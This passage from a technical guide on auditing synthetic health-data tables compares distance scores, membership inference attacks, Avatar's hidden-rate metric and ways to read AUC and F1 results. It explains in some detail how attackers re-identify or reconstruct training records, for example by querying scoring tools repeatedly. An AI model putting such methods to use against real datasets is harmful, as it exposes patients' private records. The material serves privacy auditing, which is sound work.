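| | DCR | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| synthpop, overtrained | Identical matches | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| | DCR | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

RealTabFormer is a language model that generates table rows. When Plasencia Palacios and colleagues copied records directly, most measures rose in proportion to the amount copied. The Texas column shows why DCR is useful alongside a count of exact matches. The overtrained language model reproduced almost no Texas patient records exactly, but about half of its rows were too close to real ones, presumably because it changed a value or two.

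The distance scores also agreed with the simulated attacks. An attack that tries to single out individuals scored 0.76, 0.67 and 0.79 on the tables from the overtrained language model. The distance scores were more stable between runs and much faster to compute. DCR took about 7 seconds on Adult, while an attribute inference attack based on distances took between 72 and 163 seconds. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues conclude that if the measures agree, one might as well choose by robustness and speed, which favours the distance scores.

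Five of the nine authors work for Aindo, a synthetic-data vendor that, according to Ganev and De Cristofaro, relies on a distance ratio and doesn't offer differential privacy. The measurements seem sound, but this is a reason to look closely at the design, which made the attacks and the distance scores likely to agree for two reasons. First, all the attacks were simple ones that use only the released table, and several work by finding nearest neighbours, much like the scores they were supposed to check. Second, the leaks were enormous. A competent team would notice and discard a generator whose error had doubled through overtraining. Most real cases lie between that generator and a well-trained one, and the experiments provide little evidence about tables that leak only a handful of people's data.

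### Tables that pass and still leak

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested the scores against much stronger attacks. They used three older generators. IndHist samples each column independently, BayNet learns a network of dependencies between columns, and CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other. They paired each generator with three datasets (Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a sample of the UK census) and generated more than 10,000 synthetic tables across the nine setups.

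For each setup, they picked 100 unusual records and ran a membership inference attack on each one. The attack trains 1,000 copies of the generator, known as shadow models, half of them on data that includes the target record. They also ran two tests on every synthetic table: the 5th-percentile test for DCR, and a stricter one that required the table to pass on DCR, the distance ratio and identical matches.

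In seven of the nine setups, every table passed both tests. The other two used BayNet. On the UK census, 12% of its tables failed the strict test and 1.1% failed on DCR alone, and on the bank data 0.4% failed the strict test. Yet the attacks worked, with an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial fraction of the targets in most setups and above 0.8 for some. For the census setup, the only one with a meaningful number of failures, Yao and colleagues reran the attack on only the tables that had passed. It worked just as well, so failing the test didn't indicate greater risk to the targets.

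Changing the percentile didn't help. For BayNet on Adult, all the tables passed at every cut-off tried, from the minimum to the 10th percentile. Nor did the result depend on choosing unusual people. In the same setup, attacks on all 1,000 people in the training data reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. These tables are a tenth the size of the hospital's, and leakage tends to shrink as the training data grow, so these figures aren't forecasts of the hospital's own. They do show that tables can pass these tests and still leak seriously.

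Yao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two types of diffusion model, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, trained on a Czech bank's transactions. They trained ten models of each type and generated one table from each. All twenty tables passed the DCR test. They tried to identify 200 members among 400 records per model. An attack that used only generated data found more than 5% of the members without any false positives in most cases, and more than 10% in some. An attack with access to the model's internals found over 20% for all ten TabDDPM models and for more than half of the ClavaDDPM models. The hospital can ignore the second attack because it is deleting its generator, but the attack would matter to anyone publishing the weights.

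Many papers on new generators instead use DCR as a continuous score. They report the average distance for each generator and treat those with larger averages as more private. Yao and colleagues conclude that this average has no useful relationship with risk, but their evidence is weaker than for the pass/fail tests. For the diffusion models, they report correlations between average DCR and attack success of 0.47, 0.11, 0.10 and −0.03. Each is based on ten tables, so the true correlation behind the 0.47 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.85. A correlation of 0.47 would also mean that greater distance goes with greater leakage, the opposite of what the score assumes.

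For BayNet, they compared each target's AUC with the average DCR of the tables used to attack that target and found no relationship. But those tables came from training sets that differed in a single record out of 1,000, so their average distances could hardly have varied between targets, and a flat result was almost guaranteed. The comparison does illustrate that one number for a whole table can't distinguish the people in it, but it doesn't settle whether average DCR can rank very different generators. The results of Plasencia Palacios and colleagues suggest that it can when one generator copies on a large scale and the other doesn't.

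Yao and colleagues investigated the record with the highest AUC among the older generators, 0.94. It belongs to the only person in Adult whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". When the record was in the training data, 92% of CTGAN's synthetic tables contained a row with that country, and none did when it wasn't. Anyone who sees that country in a synthetic table can therefore conclude that this person was in the training data.

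All of those tables passed every test because country is only one of Adult's 15 columns. The synthetic rows with the revealing country differed from the real person in age, occupation and other columns, and were not even the closest synthetic rows to that person.

The patient from Bhutan is in the same position. Suppose a synthetic row contains "Bhutan" but matches the patient in only four of 15 columns, so its distance to the patient is 11. Some other patient probably differs from the row in only two or three columns, so the hospital would record a DCR of 2 or 3 and see nothing unusual. The share test, which Yao and colleagues didn't run, would miss this too, because the row's nearest neighbours in both halves have no connection to Bhutan.

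The hospital should add a check for values that belong to only one training patient, since it takes a minute. Yao and colleagues concede that such a check is possible but argue that it covers only one type of leak. Other patients may stand out through a combination of three common values, and there are too many combinations to list in advance. An attack trained on examples can learn which traces matter for a given generator, while a distance score uses a fixed definition of a leak.

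### Bad tables that pass

Ganev and De Cristofaro construct tables that are obviously unsafe but pass all three tests. Ganev worked at the time for Hazy, a vendor whose product supported differential privacy, so this side of the argument has commercial interests too. But readers don't have to trust the researchers, because anyone can check the tables.

Publishing the holdout set itself would pass the distance test, because its distances to the training data are by definition the baseline. In the hospital's case, this would mean releasing the complete records of 10,000 real patients. The share test would give 0% instead of 50%, because every row is an exact copy of a holdout record. Platzer and Reutterer look for a share close to 50%, so the table would fail by their standard, but Steier and colleagues describe 50% or less as a good result, so it would pass by theirs. A real generator can't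 do this because it never sees the holdout set, but the example shows that the tests only check privacy for the training half, and only against resemblance beyond what the baseline contains.

A second construction is more realistic. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew points from a simple two-dimensional distribution and built a table containing every outlier from the training data, each shifted slightly. They then added copies of one very ordinary point, five times as many as there were training records. The table passes because no row is an exact copy and the repeated point dominates the 5th percentile, even though the table exposes every outlier.

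### When the safeguard is the leak

Many products also delete any synthetic row that matches or nearly matches a training record, for extra protection. But Platzer and Reutterer warned in 2021 that deleting exact matches reveals who was in the training data, because a large enough synthetic table would otherwise contain the missing combination of values.

Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated it on the two-dimensional data. They sampled 100,000 tables from the true distribution without training a generator, so only the filter had used the real records. After filtering, the plotted points had visible holes, each centred on an outlier in the training data. The effect is much weaker in tables with many columns, where an attacker would have to look for a hole around one particular person. Because removing rows can leak information in this way, it would be better for the hospital to change the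 training data and generate a new table than to delete the row containing "Bhutan" by hand after seeing it.

Exact scores leak information for a similar reason, because they are computed from the real data without added noise. In principle, an attacker who can submit tables and read the scores can submit two tables that differ in one row. If the number of exact matches changes, that row is a real training record. Ganev and De Cristofaro identified a target's membership this way with an AUC of 1.00 for all five generators they tested, using two requests to the scoring tool. Conventional membership attacks on the same target had AUCs from 0.51 to 0.95, and some took over a hundred hours.

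They then extended the attack from checking a known record to recovering unknown ones, by generating candidates and using the reported distances to move them closer to real people's records. Across datasets of increasing size, including Adult and a census table, they reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data. The attacker needed neither real data nor knowledge of how the generator worked. Even with two deliberately useless generators, one of which picked values at random, they recovered about 79% of the training records in a small version of Adult, so the information must have come from the scores.

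Training the generator with differential privacy didn't help. With epsilon set to 0.1 or 1, the attack still recovered more than 95% of the outliers in the small version of Adult. The guarantee limits what the generator's output can reveal about any one person. It doesn't cover the scoring tool, which reads the real records directly. A vendor could add noise to the scores, but every noisy answer uses up some of the privacy budget, the total leakage that the guarantee allows. A customer who generates tables without limit would soon exhaust it.

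The attack's success depends heavily on how much access the attacker has to the scores. With one table and one set of scores, Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the small version of Adult, where only about 100,000 different records are possible, and 68% to 87% of their guesses were wrong. They recovered nothing on the other datasets. A hospital therefore risks little by publishing one table with the statement "50.6% of rows are closer to the training data". The risk is serious for a company that lets customers score as many tables as they like. Replacing the scores with a pass/fail flag only partly fixes this, because customers can still use the flag to learn about real people.

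Ganev and De Cristofaro reported their findings to two vendors before publishing. One stopped offering the filters alongside differentially private training. The other added support for differential privacy and kept its scores.

### Avatar and its own yardsticks

Some methods, such as Avatar, come with their own privacy metrics. Avatar, which the French company Octopize sells for health data, creates one synthetic record (an avatar) for every real patient. It compresses the columns into a few combined dimensions, finds the patient's *k* nearest neighbours in that space, takes a randomly weighted average of them and converts it back into a record. Hospitals and universities use it, and researchers have used it with *k* = 2 to release data on people with multiple sclerosis.

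Because each avatar belongs to a known patient, the inventors could measure how well it hides that patient. *Local cloaking* is the number of other people's avatars that lie closer to a patient than the patient's own avatar does. The *hidden rate* is the share of patients whose nearest avatar is not their own:

LC(*xᵢ*) = number of *j* ≠ *i* with d(*xᵢ*, *aⱼ*) < d(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

HR = share of patients *xᵢ* whose nearest avatar is not *aᵢ*

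Here *aᵢ* is the avatar made from patient *xᵢ*, and the distances are measured in the compressed space. With a hidden rate of 95%, an attacker who always picks the nearest record can link at most 5% of avatars to their patients, but other attacks may link more.

Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, built an attacker who uses the method's own randomness. The attacker runs the Avatar algorithm 200 times, learns where each patient's avatars tend to land, and assigns each published avatar to the patient most likely to have produced it. An avatar can lie nearest to one patient and still be much more likely to have come from another. These are the results for *k* = 10, the default setting:

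| Dataset | Patients or records | Hidden rate | Linked by nearest distance | Linked by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 449 | 97.6% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| AIDS trial | 2,139 | 86.9% | 4.2% | 29.2% |
| California housing | 20,640 | 91.9% | 6.4% | 21.5% |

For the AIDS data, 54% of the links were correct among the 10% the attacker was most confident about. A random guess would be correct about once in two thousand attempts.

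This attacker holds the entire original table, which Lautraite and colleagues admit is hardly realistic. They use the result as a benchmark for whether the link between person and record is gone. The assumption is less of a problem than it seems when the attack is used to criticize the hidden rate, because that metric also compares the avatars with the complete original data, using a weaker rule.

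The hidden rate gave a fair idea of the danger for two other methods that Lautraite and colleagues tested, SMOTE and Simulant. SMOTE places each synthetic record at a random point between a real record and one of its neighbours. Its hidden rates were between 42% and 46% at *k* = 10, and the attack linked 35% to 54% of its records. Simulant assembles a record from the columns of several neighbours. Its hidden rates were between 96% and 99%, and the attack linked only 2% to 5% of its records. For Avatar, the method the metric was designed for, the hidden rate understated the danger by a factor of two to four.

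They also attempted reconstruction using only the published avatars. When *k* = 2, every avatar lies between two real patients, so an attacker with enough avatars can in principle locate those patients. On the breast cancer data, the attack recovered 122 of the 449 patients, and 80% of the records it proposed were correct within a small tolerance. At the same setting, the hidden rate was 97.8%, and a typical patient had 69 other avatars closer than their own. On the other two datasets the attack mostly failed, with about 5% of its proposals correct. The breast cancer table is small and has only ten columns, so it is probably close to the worst case. But *k* = 2 is the setting used for the multiple sclerosis releases, and the hidden rate shouldn't appear in a privacy assessment when it can be 97.8% for a table from which an outsider can rebuild a quarter of the patients' records.

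### A cheap alarm for copying

The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues advises against reporting similarity scores on their own as a measure of privacy. It doesn't object to distances used inside an attack, as in the hospital's strict rule. The hospital can also use the scores while building the table, as long as it doesn't offer them as evidence that the table is safe.

Distance scores take only a few seconds to compute, so they are worth using for that purpose. If a generator has memorised a large part of its training data, the share of exact matches or the share test will usually reveal it, and the hospital can stop before spending days on attacks. The hospital should use halves of equal size and choose the distance and the cut-off before looking at the results. Someone should also read the twenty or so closest rows next to the patients they resemble, to see whether each match is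 a common type of patient or an unmistakable individual.

A failed test is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the harm. Synthpop was the only generator to fail in Platzer and Reutterer's comparison, with a share of 58% on Adult. Yet in Golob and colleagues' experiments, also on Adult, synthpop revealed far less about individual training records than TabDDPM did. The two studies used training sets of different sizes, so they aren't directly comparable, but together they give reason not to rank generators by their shares.

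If the hospital's table had scored 58%, the hospital should have retrained the generator with less overfitting and tested again. Deleting the closest rows would leave holes near the real records, and drawing new tables until one passes is also filtering, but of whole tables instead of rows. At 50.6%, the hospital can rule out large-scale copying. It still doesn't know whether the patient from Bhutan is exposed, and it should keep the exact score in its internal files.

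## Membership inference attacks: how to run them and how to read the result

The distance scores left the hospital unable to tell whether the patient from Bhutan is exposed. A membership inference attack tests this directly.

### The game

One round, with the patient from Bhutan as the target, goes like this:

1. The hospital flips a coin. On heads it puts the patient's record in the training data. On tails it puts another patient's record there instead.
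2. It trains the generator and produces a synthetic table.
3. The attacker receives the table and the patient's full record, and usually also some similar real data and the generator's software.
4. The attacker returns a score, which is higher the more likely it seems that the record was in the training data.

After many rounds the hospital compares the scores with the coin flips. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) describes this as the common set-up for attacks on synthetic tables.

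The hospital's earlier nearest-row attack took much less computation because it tested all 20,000 records against one table from a single trained generator. Such a test shows how many patients that one table exposes, but it gives only one observation about the patient from Bhutan. To learn how exposed that patient is across all the tables the generator might have produced, the hospital has to retrain the generator with and without the patient's record.

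### Shadow models and counting queries

In the strongest attacks on synthetic tables, such as the one Yao and colleagues ran, the attacker draws many training sets from a similar population, swaps the target's record into half of them, trains a copy of the generator (a shadow model) on each set, and generates a table from each copy. Since the attacker knows which tables came from data containing the target, they can train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart and then apply it to the published table.

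A whole table is too large to feed to a classifier, so the attacker must summarise it. Early attacks used averages, correlations and histograms of the columns. TAPAS, an open-source toolbox for attacking synthetic data, uses counting queries, each of which counts the synthetic rows that match the target on a subset of the columns. One might count women aged 71 with diabetes, and another everyone born in Bhutan. The hospital's 15 columns allow 32,767 such queries, and the attacker uses a sample of them. The classifier learns which counts tend to rise when the target is in the training data. A query on country of birth alone would pick up the trace that the distance scores missed, because the other 14 columns don't dilute it.

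*Aim High, Stay Private* (Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues, 2025) extended TAPAS to AIM, a generator with differential privacy. The researchers wanted to publish data on about 600 University of Vermont students who had worn rings that record sleep and heart rate. Their attacker holds a random half of the real data and repeatedly runs AIM with and without the target. For each synthetic table, the attacker measures the distance from the target to the nearest row, then picks the cut-off that best separates tables made with the target from those made without it. They concluded that the AIM data resisted the attack. But one distance is a much cruder summary than a set of counts, so this is weaker evidence than a failed attack with counting queries would be.

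Shadow models need a lot of computing time and extra data. Scassola and colleagues ran the generator 1,200 times to attack a single record. If the hospital's generator takes ten minutes to train, attacking one patient's record would take more than eight days, and attacking every record in the training half would take over two centuries. The attack also used between 20 and 74 times as much extra real data as the training set contained. To do the same with 20,000 records, the hospital would have to train on fewer than 1,000 of them, and leakage tends to be worse in small tables, so the result would probably overstate the risk. The hospital could instead draw overlapping shadow training sets from all its records. That gives the simulated attacker more knowledge than most outsiders have, which errs on the side of caution.

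Experts disagree about whether shadow-model attacks, which take a lot of computation, can serve as a metric. The report behind the expert panel of Pilgram and colleagues argues against metrics that are impractical to compute for every record. Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines report in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics* that shadow models performed particularly well in their experiments. Running a fast attack on everybody and shadow models on a few people satisfies both positions.

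For someone with a unique value, the test can take little work. The hospital trains ten copies of the generator with the patient from Bhutan and ten without, and counts the tables in which "Bhutan" appears. If it appears in nine of the first ten and none of the others, no further attack is necessary. Haney and colleagues explain that this sort of leak occurs because some generators take their list of possible values from the training data, so an attacker who knows the software knows what to look for.

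### Attacks that train no copies

DOMIAS needs only the published table and a reference set of real records from the same population. For a target *x* it computes a ratio of two densities:

score(*x*) = p_S(*x*) / p_R(*x*)

Here p_S and p_R are the densities of synthetic rows and reference records around *x*. Suppose 0.3% of the synthetic rows lie near one patient, and 0.3% of the reference records do too. The ratio is 1, and the synthetic rows are there because this type of patient is common. Near another patient, the shares are 0.06% and 0.01%. The generator produces people like this at six times their rate in the population, and a likely reason is that it overfitted to this patient's record.

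Densities are hard to estimate in a table with 15 columns, many of them categorical. Scassola and colleagues converted each categorical column into columns of zeros and ones, compressed the result where necessary, and used a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump at every record and adds them up. They gave the attack five times as many reference records as training records. One of the original DOMIAS experiments used 11,000 records to test a generator trained on 500.

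Ward (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, uses the same ingredients differently. Ward's attack, Gen-LRA, measures how much better the reference data would explain the synthetic rows near the target if they included the target's record:

score(*x*) = Σ [log p_R∪{x}(*s*) − log p_R(*s*)], over the *k* synthetic rows *s* nearest to *x*

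Looking only at nearby rows keeps the rest of the table from hiding a small trace. In 1,525 runs across 35 datasets and nine types of generator, Gen-LRA ranked first more than twice as often as any competing attack. Nearest-distance attacks had good averages because of a few runs in which the generator had copied records almost exactly.

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, avoid the problem of many columns by estimating the density of a single number, the distance *d* from a real record to its nearest synthetic row. They fit one curve to the distances of members and another to those of non-members, and compute

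P(member | *d*) = f_member(*d*) / (f_member(*d*) + f_non-member(*d*))

Pathak and colleagues found this about 200,000 times faster on average than attacks with shadow models. The main version requires knowing who the members are, so the hospital can run it but an outsider can't, and they present it as a metric for auditors.

They also offer a "realistic" version for an attacker with unlabelled records, who assumes that the records closest to the synthetic data are members and the rest are not. The estimated probability of membership falls steadily as the distance grows, so this version ranks targets in the same order as the plain distance and can't have a better AUC. Pathak and colleagues report an improvement over the older distance rule in the F1 score, which depends on the cut-off.

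Some results for the main version are surprisingly high. On Texas hospital records, it correctly classified 84% of records for the neural generator CTGAN, which had trained on more than 460,000 of them. On the UK census, its accuracy for the same generator was 50.1%, about the same as guessing. So much leakage from such a large table would be unusual, and a difference between the two groups of records that is unrelated to training could produce the same figure. Anyone using the method can check for this with a negative control, which here would mean training the generator on a third group of patients and running the attack on the original two groups. If the accuracy is well above 50%, something other than training separates them.

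### ReMIA: two training runs

Scassola and colleagues looked for a method that needs more than one run but fewer than 1,200. In their relative membership inference attack (ReMIA), the attacker tries to determine which of two training sets a record came from, rather than whether it was in the training data.

The hospital could use its existing split to train one generator on the training half and another on the holdout half, then produce a synthetic table from each. The attacker trains a neural network to tell the rows of the two tables apart, continuing well past the point of overfitting, until it separates them with an AUC of 0.99. The network then sorts the 20,000 real patients into the two halves. If it does better than chance, the synthetic tables contain information about which patients each generator was trained on.

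The two training sets may also share records. If each set has *s* records and a fraction *f* of them are unique to that set, the test needs *s*(1 + *f*) records in total. With *f* = 0.5, the hospital could train each generator on 13,333 patients, which is closer to the size of the full dataset.

Nobody would face this puzzle in real life, and Scassola and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism for speed. To see what they lost, they compared ReMIA with other attacks on generators trained on 1,000 rows. These are some of the AUCs for the census dataset Adult. PrivBayes is a version of BayNet with differential privacy.

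| Generator | DOMIAS | ReMIA | Shadow models, typical target | Shadow models, outlier target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| synthpop | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Aindo | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| CTGAN | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| PrivBayes, epsilon 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Three employees of the vendor Aindo wrote ReMIA, and Aindo staff also co-wrote the favourable test of distance scores by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues. ReMIA's comparison of eleven generators includes Aindo's own, which it ranked fourth leakiest on Adult. That result doesn't flatter the company, but Aindo has an interest in a test that takes little compute. The abstract's claim that ReMIA is about as sensitive as the best attacks is too generous, because shadow models aimed at an outlier scored 16 points higher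 on average across three datasets.

ReMIA's scores also had no significant correlation with the outlier attack (0.17), compared with 0.64 for shadow models aimed at a typical record. But on Adult, ReMIA and the outlier attack ranked the seven generators they both tested in the same order, except for one swapped pair, so the disagreement must come from the other two datasets. Some disagreement is also expected, because the outlier attack measures the risk to a single unusual person, whereas ReMIA averages over everyone. A generator can easily be safe on average but unsafe for one person, and ReMIA won't detect that.

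### Diffusion models, language models and linked tables

A diffusion model is trained by adding noise to records and learning to remove it. It usually removes noise a little better from records it was trained on, so an attacker who has the model can add noise to a target's record and measure the error. In the MIDST challenge, a 2025 competition, teams attacked diffusion models trained on tables, with and without access to the models' internals. The winning team found that the best attacks designed for image generators failed on tables, so it trained a small neural network on the errors, measured at several noise levels and with many draws of the noise.

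Attacks that don't use the model's internals give widely varying results for the diffusion model TabDDPM. The auditor's metric from Pathak and colleagues classified 79.5% of records correctly on American intensive-care data, but only between 50.1% and 51.6% on three other datasets. ReMIA had an AUC of 0.50 against TabDDPM on the Adult dataset, although Golob and colleagues had found that the model revealed a lot about its training records on the same dataset at the same size. Scassola and colleagues note that every generator without a significant risk in their tests also produced poor data, so their TabDDPM had probably trained badly. An attack score applies to a specific generator, with specific settings, on a specific dataset, so a hospital can't use a published score to judge the risk of its own generator.

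Language models that write table rows as text leak differently, by reproducing memorised strings of digits. Ward's attack on them, LevAtt, looks for these strings, and it identified members almost perfectly for some recent generators. Most other attacks compare numbers by size, so they treat 48,213 and 48,214 as almost the same, but the relevant sign of memorisation is that the model reproduced the first four digits in order.

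Ward also studied databases with several linked tables. If a hospital published one table of patients, another of admissions and a third of prescriptions, an attack on the patient table alone would ignore most of what the generator had learned about each person. Ward's multi-table attack, MT-MIA, represents each person as a small network of linked rows and compares people using a graph neural network, which is designed for such data. It needs only the synthetic data, not copies of the generator. Single-table attacks systematically understated the leakage it found. Two generators that produced realistic databases, ClavaDDPM and RelDiff, leaked substantially, while a third with much less realistic output leaked less. The part of the database where ClavaDDPM leaked varied by dataset, so testing only the table that looks most sensitive could miss the leak.

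### What the attacks cost

The run that produces the published table counts as one.

| Attack | Generator runs | Extra real data, as a multiple of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest synthetic row | 1 | 1 |
| Density of nearest distances (auditor's version) | 1 | 1 |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 6 |
| ReMIA | 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Shadow models with counting queries | 1,200 per target | 20 to 74 |

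The figures for extra data come from experiments with small training sets, mostly 1,000 records. A tester could use less extra data, but the attack would be weaker. Data is the tighter constraint for the hospital, which has one extra record for each training record. That is enough for the distance methods and ReMIA, but not for DOMIAS as Scassola and colleagues ran it.

### Reading an AUC of 0.53

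Suppose the hospital tries an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. At its strictest threshold, the attack flags 30 members and only 1 non-member. Its AUC is 0.53, though, and a manager reading that number would probably approve the release.

The AUC can't distinguish this from a much more harmless situation. Imagine an attack whose scores follow the same bell curve for members and non-members, except that the members' curve sits about a tenth of a standard deviation higher:

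| Where the leak is | AUC | Members flagged for 1 non-member flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on a few people | 0.53 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Spread evenly over everyone | 0.53 | 1 or 2 of 1,000 |

An evenly spread leak gives the attacker almost no information about anyone, while a concentrated leak seriously exposes 30 people. The AUC obscures that exposure because it gives all 1,000 members the same weight. Pathak and colleagues, following earlier work on attacks against classifiers, therefore want testers to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. In the concentrated case, the true positive rate is 3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

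The result at the strict threshold is also stronger statistical evidence than the AUC. With these sample sizes, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so 0.53 is 2.3 standard errors above guessing, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. If the attack were guessing, at least 30 of the 31 records it flagged would be members only about once in 67 million tries. This calculation assumes that the hospital fixed the threshold before looking at the results, which it can do by choosing the threshold on one set of records and counting on another.

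### When members are rare

Accusations become less reliable when most targets are non-members, as in the insurer's search of a whole region. Suppose 1% of the attacker's targets are members, so a list of 100,000 people contains 1,000 members. With the same error rates, the attack flags 3% of the members (30 people) and 0.1% of the 99,000 non-members (99 people). This means 23% of the accusations are correct, compared with 97% in the hospital's test.

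If *p* is the share of members among the targets, the general formula is

share of accusations that are correct = TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, the share of correct accusations depends heavily on the false positive rate. The hospital's estimate of 0.1% is very imprecise because it rests on one false positive among 1,000 non-members. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%, and over that range the share of correct accusations falls from 92% to 5%. If the hospital had tested all 10,000 patients in its holdout set and found 10 false positives, the interval would shrink to between 0.05% and 0.18%, and the share of correct accusations would lie between 14% and 39%. The hospital should therefore test many more non-members.

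An accusation that is wrong three times out of four can still do damage. An insurer who refuses to cover anyone on the list of 129 also harms the 99 who were wrongly accused. Being on the list raises the attacker's estimated probability that a person is a member from 1% to 23%, which may be enough to justify looking into them further.

### The relative F1 score

Health researchers usually summarise a membership attack with the F1 score, the combination of precision (the share of accusations that are correct) and recall (the TPR). It has a baseline problem. An attacker who ignores the synthetic data and calls every target a member has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, which gives

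F_naive = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

When half the targets are members, an attack that labels every target a member gets an F1 score of 0.67. Pathak and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.633 for TabDDPM and 0.333 for CTGAN on the UK census, but the attack's accuracy was 50.1% in both cases, about what guessing would give. The F1 score was higher for TabDDPM because the attack labelled more people as members.

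Pilgram and colleagues' panel agreed that testers should report F1 relative to this baseline. The appendix to their paper gives the formula:

F_rel = (F1 − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive)

A score of 0 means that the synthetic data gave the attacker no advantage over calling everyone a member, and 1 means a perfect attack. The panel wants *p* to be the real share of members among the people an attacker might target, which is the sampling fraction if the training data are a random sample of the population. Most published tests use 50%. The paper's example is a census that covers almost everyone. An attack on it could reach an F1 of 0.95, but nearly all of that success would come from knowing that almost everybody is in a census, so cancelling the release wouldn't protect anyone.

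Pilgram and colleagues suggested 0.2 as a starting point for an acceptable relative score because several earlier papers had used it, with adjustments for the sensitivity of the data, the potential harm and the consent that people had given. Their expert panel reached a stable consensus that it was uncertain about this threshold. Some experts considered any default inadequate, since people would rely on it without thinking about context. Others saw too little evidence for this particular number. A hospital that reports a score "below the recommended threshold of 0.2" is therefore claiming support that the panel did not give.

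Like an average, the relative F1 score can also hide an attack that identifies a few people with high precision. In the example with 30 members and 1 non-member flagged, precision is 97% but recall is only 3%, so F1 is 0.06. The baseline is 0.67, so the relative score is −1.8, far worse than guessing, even though the attack identified 30 people. If members make up 1% of the targets, the relative score is 0.03, still well below 0.2.

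The panel's guidance allows the tester to weight precision and recall differently, using F_β, a general form of the score. If precision counts ten times as much as recall (β = 0.1), the balanced example scores 0.74 against a baseline of 0.50, and the relative score becomes 0.48. The same attack on the same table therefore passes or fails depending on a weight that the hospital itself chooses. I'd treat the relative F1 as a useful correction for prevalence and report the raw counts at a strict threshold next to it.

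### When a low score means little

A low score can mean that the generator leaks little or that the attack was weak. Haney and colleagues found that the second explanation was common. They successfully attacked every combination of dataset and generator they tried, including many that open-source packages with default settings would have classified as safe. Their post gives no figures, and Desfontaines runs a privacy technology consultancy, so it's reasonable to want more detail. But their reasons are plausible. Whether an attack works often depends on tuning its parameters to the dataset and the generator. No attack was best everywhere, and even among simple distance attacks, the distance function that worked against one generator failed against another.

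The hospital can run several attacks and report the best, but it should choose the best attack on one part of the records and report that attack's score on another. Otherwise, the reported score may be high by chance. If the hospital tries ten useless attacks on its 2,000 records, the chance that at least one reaches an AUC of 0.53 is about one in ten.

Attacking too few targets can also make an unsafe table look safe. Suppose 30 of the hospital's 10,000 training patients are badly exposed. If the hospital attacks 100 patients at random, it will miss all 30 about three times out of four. With 1,000 patients, that chance drops to about 4%. The choice of targets also matters. Haney and colleagues had much more success when they picked targets to suit the dataset and the generator than when they drew them at random.

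The best safeguard is a positive control, a deliberately leaky release that the attack should catch. *CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026), a paper on a release method with differential privacy, shows how to build one. Nnona ran four attacks on 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members from the Adult dataset, with an attacker who saw 900 synthetic rows. For the control, Nnona presented 900 random training rows as synthetic and added 200 of the members under attack, because a random selection would have included only about 104 of them. About 300 of the 3,000 members then had an exact copy in the released table.

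An attack that looks for exact copies should find the 300 copied records and guess on the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.55. Nnona reports results as an advantage, 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, so the expected value was 0.10, and the measured value was 0.098. The other three attacks also detected the copies. After these checks, Nnona reported that no attack on the actual Adult releases achieved an advantage above 0.035. On a larger dataset of bank customers, the control separated members from non-members only weakly, so the low scores there are less reassuring.

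A control of this size shows only that the attacks detect a table that copies a tenth of the people under test. The 95% interval around Nnona's nearest-neighbour AUCs was about 0.015 on either side, and a table that copied 30 of the 3,000 members would raise the AUC by only 0.005, so those attacks could miss 30 complete medical records.

Scassola and colleagues address part of this with a graded control. Their leaky generator copies a fraction *p* of the training records and fills the rest of the table with real records from other people. A perfect attack identifies the copied members and guesses on the others, so its AUC should be *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or (1 + *p*)/2. They raised *p* in steps and compared each attack's AUC with this ideal, and ReMIA's stayed close to it. The hospital can run a similar test in reverse, planting 1,000 copies, then 300, 100 and 30, until the attack stops working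 at its strict threshold. The last count at which it still works is the smallest leak of this kind the hospital could have detected, and it belongs in the privacy report beside the score.

However, copies of whole rows are the easiest leak to find. The patient from Bhutan would more likely leave a trace in one or two columns, so the hospital should also plant rows that keep a patient's country of birth and diagnosis and take all other values from other people. If the attack misses those rows, the hospital can conclude very little about that patient from a low score.

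## Attribute inference and singling out: separating leakage from ordinary prediction

The hospital chose attribute inference as its main test because it fears that someone will learn a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The result is harder to interpret than a membership attack's, because an attacker can be right about a patient whose record had no effect on the table.

### Why a correct guess need not be a leak

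Suppose a colleague knows a patient's age, sex and postcode, looks at the hospital's synthetic table and correctly concludes that the patient has high blood pressure. If most people of that age have it, the table would have suggested the same answer even if the hospital had left the patient out of the training data. If every correct guess counted as a leak, tables would look more dangerous the more accurate they were, and a table of random values would look safest.

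Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, point out that an influential earlier attack could infer a person's secret value precisely even when that person was not in the data. Researchers call this the base-rate problem. An attribute inference test therefore needs a baseline that shows how good the guesses would be without the person's own record.

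### Three ways to guess

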